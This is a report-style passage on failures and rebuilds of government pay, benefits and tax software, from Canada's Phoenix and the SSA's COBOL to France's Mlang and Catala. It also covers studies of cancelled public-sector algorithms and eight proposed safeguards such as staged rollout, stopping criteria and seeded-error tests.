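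To save money, the government had already moved the pay work of 46 departments to one centre in New Brunswick and replaced about 1,200 pay advisers with about 550 staff there. Phoenix went live in early 2016, replacing a system that was about 40 years old. When Phoenix began paying people too much, too little or nothing at all, the government had no old system to go back to and too few people who could work out pay by hand.

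Ten years later, staff are still clearing the errors. As of September 2025, more than 233,000 pay transactions were outstanding, affecting over 133,000 public servants, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* (2026). The government plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, a commercial system. The Canadian Press' *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026) lists the pay department among the first organisations due to switch, in 2027.

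The backlog makes the switch to Dayforce riskier. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) warns that existing errors could carry over. If an employee's file contains the wrong salary when it moves, Dayforce can pay the wrong amount even if its calculations are correct.

In January 2026 the government nevertheless shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems for so long. The concern is reasonable because every department that stays on Phoenix needs staff who understand it. But the faster schedule leaves less time to clean up the records and prepare each department, and Phoenix itself had problems because it was launched before it was ready.

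It is also unclear whether the new system will save money. *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) is the reply to the audit from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the pay department. In it, the department accepts that it must improve its plan for the backlog and develop measures of whether a transaction will cost less to process with Dayforce than with Phoenix.

### Social Security's 60 million lines of COBOL

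The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays more than 65 million people using software written largely in COBOL, a business programming language that dates from around 1960. The agency has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025). It uses the code to issue Social Security numbers, manage payments and calculate what each person should receive.

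In March 2025, Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to move this software to another programming language within months. A former SSA technologist told the magazine that even minor changes could cause failures across several programmes. Dan Hon, a consultant who helps governments modernise services, said in the same report that the timetable made sense only for someone who wasn't worried about people getting the wrong benefits or none. Reader Supported News reprinted the report as *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*.

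The Social Security Administration's earlier plan suggests a more realistic timescale. The agency started a migration in 2017 that was meant to take five years, but stopped it in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund*.

There is little sign that the rapid migration happened. The Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* (2026), which is current to late February 2026, still describes the agency as modernising its systems "over several years". This may be standard wording, so it is only weak evidence that the agency did not complete DOGE's planned migration within months.

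According to the same report, many of the improvements that auditors have recommended require software changes, and the SSA intends to make them in the new systems instead of the old ones. This avoids doing the work twice, but if the new systems are late, the improvements will be late too, and claimants will have to live with the known weaknesses until then.

### A French rebuild that matched the old system

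France has a more encouraging case. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko describe how they rebuilt part of the software that calculates the country's income tax. The French tax authority writes the tax rules in M, its own programming language dating from 1990. A compiler then translates about 90,000 lines of these rules into a form a computer can run.

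By 1995 the authority needed the program to handle returns from several years together, which M could not express. None of the authority's staff had the expertise to extend M, so they added a layer in another language, C, that ran the M rules several times with different settings. This layer grew to 35,000 lines. The authority kept it secret because it feared attacks on its computers, so taxpayers could not reproduce their bills even after most of the M rules became public.

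The researchers' replacement, Mlang, compiles the existing 90,000 lines of tax rules written in M, so the authority's specialists could keep working in the language they knew. The researchers also designed a small companion language to replace the secret layer.

Working out what M's instructions meant still took over a year. One difficulty was that M distinguishes a blank box from a zero. A simplified rule in the paper gives a minimum tax break to most households and a larger one to those with more than two children. The rule adds zero to the number of children before comparing it with two, so that a household that left the box blank gets the minimum tax break instead of a blank result. A programmer tidying the code could easily delete this step because it looks pointless.

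M also rounds in an unusual way, which the researchers could not have learned from any statute. Ordinary rounding of a positive number adds 0.5 and drops the decimals, but M adds 0.50005, probably to offset tiny inaccuracies in the computer's arithmetic. An intermediate result of 10.49996 therefore becomes 11 in M, while ordinary rounding gives 10.

At first they had no access to the old system's internals, so they typed invented households into the authority's simplified online calculator and adjusted their version until the answers agreed. Because of these results, officials agreed to let them read the old compiler's source code in the authority's offices, but not take any of it away.

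They tested Mlang in several ways:

- The authority's lawyers write test households by hand each year. The researchers found 476 that they could use, and Mlang gave the official answer for all of them.
- They randomly altered these households to produce 1,267 more, and again matched every result. But the new households resembled the old ones and exercised few new situations.
- They used a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs automatically and looks for ones that make a program behave in new ways. It produced about 30,000 valid households, which they reduced to 275. These covered rules that the official tests had never reached and exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

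Speed was not a problem either. For one household, the main calculation took about two milliseconds, compared with 1.5 in the old system.

The match is impressive, but the researchers had only part of the official test collection. They had no tests for the special rules that apply when the authority changes a tax bill after an audit. The program also has 2,459 possible inputs, so even thousands of households cover only a tiny share of the combinations.

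A perfect match with the old system also doesn't show that either system follows the law. If an M rule misstates the tax code, Mlang will calculate the wrong tax. Having only to match the old system made the researchers' job easier, because they always had an official answer to compare with and never had to decide whether it was lawful.

In 2020, Mlang's developers expected all French tax returns to go through the new compiler within a few years. They closed their public copy of the code to further changes in January 2026, according to MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, and code.gouv.fr's *Mlang* lists a version in the tax authority's own collection. The authority therefore seems to have taken over the project, though the listing doesn't prove that it now uses Mlang to calculate real tax bills.

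### Writing the code beside the law

Merigoux and other researchers also developed Catala, a programming language for people who want to start from the statute. A lawyer and a programmer work together and put the code for each provision directly below its text. If Parliament changes a paragraph, they can see which lines to change. If the Australian penalty system had been written this way, a lawyer could have seen that the provision said "may" but the code below it made cancellation automatic.

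This approach can find errors that comparison with an old program would miss. *Catala* (2021), which introduced the programming language of the same name, used it to write out the rules for French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation.

Housing benefits were harder to replicate. *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023) describes an attempt to reproduce the rules in CRISTAL, the system the French family benefits agency uses, and notes that few earlier projects had tried to reproduce a government program in live use. The researchers could not see CRISTAL's source code, so they worked from the law and interviewed the officials who write it.

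*Rules, Computation and Politics* reports that developers had to make many small choices that nobody noticed, such as simplifying a rule or applying it imprecisely. No official had an overview of the whole area of law, and errors in published legal texts were normal. Without the source code, the researchers could not measure how many payments the developers' choices affected. But their findings suggest that even a team that starts from the statute will have to ask someone what it means, and may not find anyone who is sure.

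Researchers have also built a tool that writes tests for Catala programs. *CUTECat* (2024) runs a program on one example, records which conditions decided the result, and works out an example that would take a different path. This reaches unusual cases much faster than guessing, but a person still has to say what the law requires in each one.

Catala is less proven than Mlang. By March 2026 its developers had completed two proofs of concept with the French benefits and tax agencies, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). A proof of concept shows that the method can work on real rules, but not that it can handle monthly payments to millions of families.

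### What AI translation changes

DOGE reportedly wanted to use AI to translate the SSA's COBOL code, and translation is the part of a rebuild where AI can most obviously save time. AI could also help people read old code, describe what each part does, and suggest test cases.

The evidence from research on turning law directly into code is more mixed. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) tested whether language models could translate tax law into the programming language Catala, which they say takes people hours per section. They collected 591 provisions that lawyers and programmers had already translated, used most of them to train or guide language models, and kept 89 for the final test. They considered the results about as good as those for other programming languages and concluded that automating the work looks feasible.

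But they measured whether the models' code was grammatically valid and how closely it resembled the human version, not whether it calculated the right benefit. In one of their examples, a housing benefit rule, the human version applied an amount of €8,181 from January to September 2023. The model's version was nearly identical but applied that amount until the end of December. With that version, anyone whose benefit depended on the rule in the last three months of the year could have received the wrong amount.

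These models are old by now, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Finding the mistakes that remain is the harder problem. If AI translated all 60 million lines of the SSA's COBOL and reviewers checked 200 lines an hour, they would need 300,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 170 people. Nearly every line would look right, so reviewers would face the same difficulty as officials checking benefit decisions that are seldom wrong. An agency could also use AI to write the tests, but if the same model gets a rule wrong in the same way in both the code and the test, the code will pass.

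Companies that rewrite their own software can more easily define what the new version should do. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner published an account of porting Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. Users of such a tool mostly want their programs to behave as they did before, so the old version is a good standard for the new one. A benefits agency can't assume that its old software is a good standard, because that software may produce unlawful decisions.

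Suppose an AI translation of the old code calculates a claimant's benefit as $412 a month, and code written from the statute calculates it as $398. With faster translation, the agency finds the discrepancy sooner, but a lawyer still has to decide which amount is right. Sometimes lawyers can't agree, as in Australia's long dispute over income apportionment.

### Running two systems side by side

The usual safeguard during a switch is parallel running. The agency puts the same cases through the old and new systems, pays people according to the old one, and investigates the differences before it changes over. Australia did this with its calculation engine, at no cost to claimants.

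A comparison shows only whether two systems agree, which is different from whether they are right.

| Old system | New system | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Match |
| Right | Wrong | Difference |
| Wrong | Right | Difference |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Match |

In a hypothetical example, an agency runs 100,000 claims through its old and new systems. The old one gets 2,000 wrong and the new one 1,500, including 1,000 that both get wrong in the same way. Their results differ on 1,500 claims. The new system is right on 1,000 of these and the old one on 500.

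If the project team treats the old system as correct and changes the new one to match, it will fix 500 errors and introduce 1,000. The new system will then get 2,000 claims wrong, as many as the old one. If the team checks each difference against the law, it can reduce the errors to 1,000. Those remaining errors never appear on its list of differences because both systems give the same wrong answer. To find them, the team needs test cases with answers worked out from the statute.

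Checking 1,500 differences one by one, at half an hour each, would take 750 hours. The work will take less time than that because many of the differences will share a cause, such as a rounding rule, and fixing that cause will clear hundreds at once.

The number of cases in a trial also matters. Even if both Australian engines had agreed on all 784 age pension claims, the true rate of disagreement on similar claims could have been nearly 0.4 percent, or almost 4,000 in every million. If a rare circumstance affects one claim in 10,000, there is about a 92 percent chance that none of the 784 claims would have included it. The trial also couldn't show how the new engine would treat unemployed people or students. Agencies should therefore add unusual cases to a trial and not rely only on the claims that happen to arrive.

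Some faults appear only at certain times. Universal Credit's double paydays depend on the calendar, and some rules matter only at the end of the tax year. A month-long comparison will miss many of these faults. Running both systems for a full year would catch more, but someone would have to maintain two programs and apply every change in the law to both, which is the expense Canada wants to limit.

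Parallel running also can't test how people respond to the new system, because only the old one sends them letters and stops their payments. It would probably have missed the enrolment losses in Indiana, where the calculations were not the main problem. A gradual rollout can reveal such losses if the agency compares offices on the old and new systems, and the agency can move people back if it keeps the old process staffed.

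## Cancelled systems and the safeguards that make cancelling possible

Some agencies stop using a troubled system instead of rebuilding it, and either give its work to staff or drop the work altogether. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 government systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers belonged to the Data Justice Lab and worked with the charity Carnegie UK.

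### Why agencies stopped 61 systems

Redden and colleagues asked researchers and campaign groups in each country for examples, then searched news reports, official documents and websites. They studied 12 cases in more depth and interviewed 23 people. Of the 61 systems, 32 concerned policing and justice, 12 benefits and welfare fraud, and five child protection.

| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
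|---|---|
| The agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company withdrew the product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Most systems had several of these factors, so the numbers add up to more than 61. The 19 cases counted under legal action were nine city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing and ten legal challenges, eight of which succeeded.

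Agencies stopped 31 of the systems after they had gone into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and Redden and colleagues warn that some of the police forces involved may already have tried the technology. Excluding these cases, 31 of 43 systems, or 72 percent, were already making or shaping real decisions when agencies stopped them.

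### From discovery to shutdown

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, some of them run by companies. In 24 cases an owner had abandoned the algorithm, and in the other 16 it was still in use. The study therefore allows some comparison between abandoned and surviving systems, which a list of cancellations can't provide.

The researchers divide the process into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Someone learns that the algorithm exists or does harm, critics investigate it and publicise what they find, and the owner responds and decides what to do. The last phase covers what happens after shutdown. Campaigns often repeat or skip phases.

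The owners of most abandoned systems chose to end them, sometimes quickly. Oregon's human services department dropped a child welfare tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. The cases that went to court took years. Lawyers for people who received home care in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

Algorithms also lasted longer when the people they affected didn't know about them. Missouri made its plans for a home-care algorithm public before launch. Legal aid groups, outside researchers and home care nurses then filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate its effects. Johnson and colleagues cite Missouri as an example of how early notice can help stop an algorithm before it does harm.

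A stand-alone product such as a chatbot was easier to abandon than software that other work depended on. When courts struck down algorithms that assessed people for care, officials rushed to train human assessors.

Most owners who abandoned an algorithm after using it did not reconsider its past decisions. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others received no compensation. Suppliers can also sell a cancelled product elsewhere. PredPol, a predictive policing company, renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software.

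### What these samples leave out

Both studies relied heavily on public sources, so they are more likely to include systems that journalists had covered. Suppose agencies cancel 100 systems and the press covers 20 of them. A researcher who finds all 20 but only 8 of the other 80 will have 28 cases, 71 percent of them with press coverage, although the true share is 20 percent. This effect may partly explain the high counts for media and campaigns in both studies.

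An agency that drops a weak model after an internal test may leave no public record, so cancellation may be more common, and less dramatic, than the samples suggest. Johnson and colleagues also chose cases with enough published material to build a timeline, searched in English, and counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it. Neither study measured whether people received better decisions after the system ended.

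### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department cancelled a fraud model after a pilot and left an unusually full account of its reasons. The city tried to build a model that would treat people fairly and, unlike some other agencies, tested it for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The French family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias either.

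Smart Check examined applications for social assistance and flagged those that seemed to need further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data, and an enforcement employee checked its output. The city analysed bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. It said it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

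One way to measure such bias is to compare how often a model flags honest people in different groups. If it flags 150 of 1,000 honest women and 100 of 1,000 honest men, honest women are 50 percent more likely to face a needless investigation.

Early tests of Smart Check showed bias, and the city revised the model. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the revised model still showed some biases on real applications, including one against women, and the city scrapped it. The Pulitzer Center, which carries the investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city found the system was still not "fair and effective". A model can pass a test on old cases and fail on new ones if the people officials investigated in the past differ from those who apply now.

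Amsterdam had already invested "a vast amount of time and money" in the project, but stopping it was easier than stopping a system in full use. The city had no years of false debts to trace and repay, and it could return to its existing way of choosing applications. Some applicants may have been investigated needlessly during the pilot, but Michigan had tens of thousands of fraud findings to recheck when it stopped its software after two years.

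### Eight safeguards

An agency can make a system easier to stop before it knows whether it will need to stop it. None of the studies described so far compares agencies with a particular safeguard to similar agencies without it, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases.

| Safeguard | How it helps | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Public justification and approval | People can object before anyone depends on the system | Parts in use; the full procedure is a proposal |
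| Staged rollout | Fewer people are exposed while the agency compares results | Used, including in randomised trials |
| Stopping criteria set beforehand | Money already spent has less influence on the decision | Proposed |
| Power to pause | New harm stops while staff investigate | Used, with mixed results |
| Complete decision records | Staff can find and recalculate wrong decisions | Not tested directly; gaps have blocked corrections |
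| Retained manual capacity | Staff can decide claims after a shutdown | Used after failures; not tested directly |
| Seeded-error tests | Managers learn what reviewers miss | Used in airport security; proposed for benefits |
| Expiry dates | Use ends unless someone justifies it again | Proposed |

### Justification before use

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight to address the weakness of human review. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that software is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports any human review it plans to rely on. The public would then examine this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who now have to prove harm after the launch.

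Missouri's early notice and the city councils' bans show that some of these safeguards can work. But approval is a weak safeguard when the people giving it lack information or time. New Zealand's parliament approved wider automation of benefits without a select committee stage, and the Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt from a proposal that didn't mention income averaging. Publishing the business rules and some worked examples would have made the averaging much harder to hide.

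This safeguard takes months, and an agency can't seek public approval for every software update. But small changes can matter. HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the Child Benefit process after a decision at a staff workshop. A workable rule might require fresh approval whenever a change affects who loses money or what evidence staff see before a payment stops.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that oversight should cover the whole life of a benefits system. They want claimants, caseworkers and developers to take part from when an agency first defines the problem. Their definition of oversight includes the power to suspend or end a system. Their recommendations draw on earlier research and a workshop with officials, advocates, technical and legal experts, and people who receive benefits.

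A contract can take away a government's power to stop using a system. Indiana's contract with IBM still bound the state when the new process failed, and the two sides ended up in court. Redden and colleagues also report that Los Angeles County dropped a child welfare tool after a pilot because the county couldn't see how different facts affected a family's score. When governments write these contracts, they can ask for access to the rules and data, and for a way out that doesn't require the supplier's consent. *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, proposes changes to procurement to avoid dependence on one supplier, along with mandatory reporting of incidents.

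Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that the hearing officers who hear appeals often defer to the algorithm, or have no other basis for a decision because the algorithm has replaced the older criteria. They recommend using information from appeals and customer service calls to monitor the whole system. If software regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little home care, for example, senior staff should correct the software rather than leave caseworkers to adjust each file.

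Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban offer these as recommendations, and they accept that research hasn't yet established which kinds of oversight work best in benefits programs. They propose paying claimants for their time and helping them understand technical documents. They also warn that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings that agencies expect from automation.

### Rollout and stopping criteria

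In a staged rollout, an agency starts with a few offices or a small share of cases and expands only if the results are good. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried a predictive policing system called PRECOBS, commissioned an independent review and then decided not to continue. But the trial lasted four years, and a pilot that long can be hard to tell from ordinary use. An agency can also assign cases at random and measure harm with outside data, as in Colorado's child protection trial.

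A pilot needs enough people to reveal the problem. It would need nearly 700 honest applicants of each sex to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between women and men in the invented example above, at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 300 of each, it would miss the difference more than half the time. The pilot must also use the same process as the full launch, which HMRC's pilot did not.

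Managers who have spent years on a project may explain away a bad result, but criteria set beforehand make that harder. An agency could commit to stopping if, for example, the model flags honest women more than 1.2 times as often as honest men, or finds no more errors than random selection. A Dutch guide described in TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) takes a step in this direction by having agencies ask which bias test results they would accept. Redden and colleagues similarly want suppliers to prove that a tool is safe, judged by characteristics defined beforehand.

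A rigid threshold can also stop a good system by chance. In a pilot with 300 honest applicants of each sex and a true flagging rate of 10 percent for both, the women's rate would exceed 1.2 times the men's roughly a fifth of the time. The agency should therefore set the sample size and the allowance for chance along with the threshold.

### Pausing, records and staff

A pause needs someone with the authority to order it, software that can carry it out, and a rule for claimants who are waiting. Australia's employment department lacked such software, and its system kept cancelling some payments during a pause. HMRC did better and stopped its new enquiries within weeks.

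The third requirement determines who bears the cost of a pause. Suppose a pause leaves 10,000 claims undecided, 95 percent of them valid and each worth $300 a week. Paying everyone would cost $150,000 a week in invalid claims. Paying nobody would keep $2.85 million a week from people who are entitled to it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when they can't provide oversight in time.

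Complete records let an agency correct decisions made before the pause. For each case, the agency would keep the facts it used and their source, the version of the rules, the result, and any change a reviewer made. Staff could then find every decision that used a faulty rule and redo it. Gaps in the files kept Australia and Denmark from correcting many old debts this way.

Even a perfect record of an averaged income doesn't show what the person earned each fortnight, so the agency also has to keep the original payslips. Keeping bank statements and medical reports for decades puts people's privacy at risk, which is a reason for strict access rules and a retention period that matches the time people have to challenge a decision.

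Michigan was able to return fraud decisions to trained staff in 2015, and Redden and colleagues report that a 2017 state law required manual assessment. Canada had too few people who could calculate pay by hand when its Phoenix pay system failed. If an agency made a million decisions a year and each took a person 30 minutes, it would need about 300 staff to decide them all by hand, or about 15 to decide a random 5 percent.

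Those 15 people would keep their skills, and the agency could compare their decisions with the software's. They could not take over if the software stopped, because one month's claims would take them 20 months. The agency would still need a plan to train others quickly and continue existing payments in the meantime.

### Regular tests and expiry dates

An agency could plant files with known errors among those its reviewers handle, to check whether review still works as staff change and get used to the software. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and recording whether the screener notices them. This shows that an organisation can run such tests as part of ordinary work, though a gun in a suitcase is more clear-cut than a misjudged claim. A benefits agency would mainly need experts' time to prepare the files.

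A test is useful only if the agency acts on a bad result. If the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60 to 20 percent, the agency could reduce their caseload, send them fewer and more doubtful files, or pause the software. The agency should choose its response in advance, for the same reason that it sets stopping criteria in advance.

An expiry date ends permission to use a system after, say, three years, unless the agency presents new evidence that the system works. Without an expiry date, a system continues until someone acts to stop it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban propose a milder version, in which regular public reports give agencies and oversight bodies a chance to decide whether a system is still justified.

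Giving a system permission to operate that expires unless renewed suits a fraud score better than the program that calculates everyone's pension. An agency can keep paying people after switching off a fraud score, but if a pension program expired without a replacement, people would be left without money. Officials would extend its permission every time, so the review could become a formality. Independently testing such programs against the legislation at fixed intervals is probably more useful than setting an expiry date.

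### Delay, cost and the errors of staff

Safeguards delay good systems as well as bad ones. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, its staff get 4 percent of them wrong, and new software would get only 2 percent wrong. A three-month delay would then lead to 5,000 extra errors. But a hidden fault in the software that affected a tenth of cases and went unnoticed for a year would produce 100,000 wrong decisions. If all errors matter equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of such a fault by more than 5 percentage points.

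A long approval process for software that only renews payments would mainly burden claimants with more forms, but a slower start is justified for software that stops payments or creates debts. An agency can shorten the delay by running the new system alongside the old one while it seeks approval.

Agencies that automate because they are short of money may be unable to pay for spare staff, larger archives and regular tests. But they should weigh that expense against the cost of correcting errors, much of which falls on claimants and later governments. An agency that can't afford the safeguards has reason to doubt the savings it expects from the software.

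The hardest objection to cancelling a system is that it leaves people with the errors of the manual process. Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check doesn't show that its staff flag applications fairly. If staff had wrongly flagged 180 of every 1,000 honest women and 100 of every 1,000 honest men, a model that wrongly flagged 150 women and 100 men would have been an improvement, even though it was biased. An agency that sets criteria for stopping a system should therefore apply the same tests to its staff, on similar cases, before deciding whether to keep the system or the manual process.
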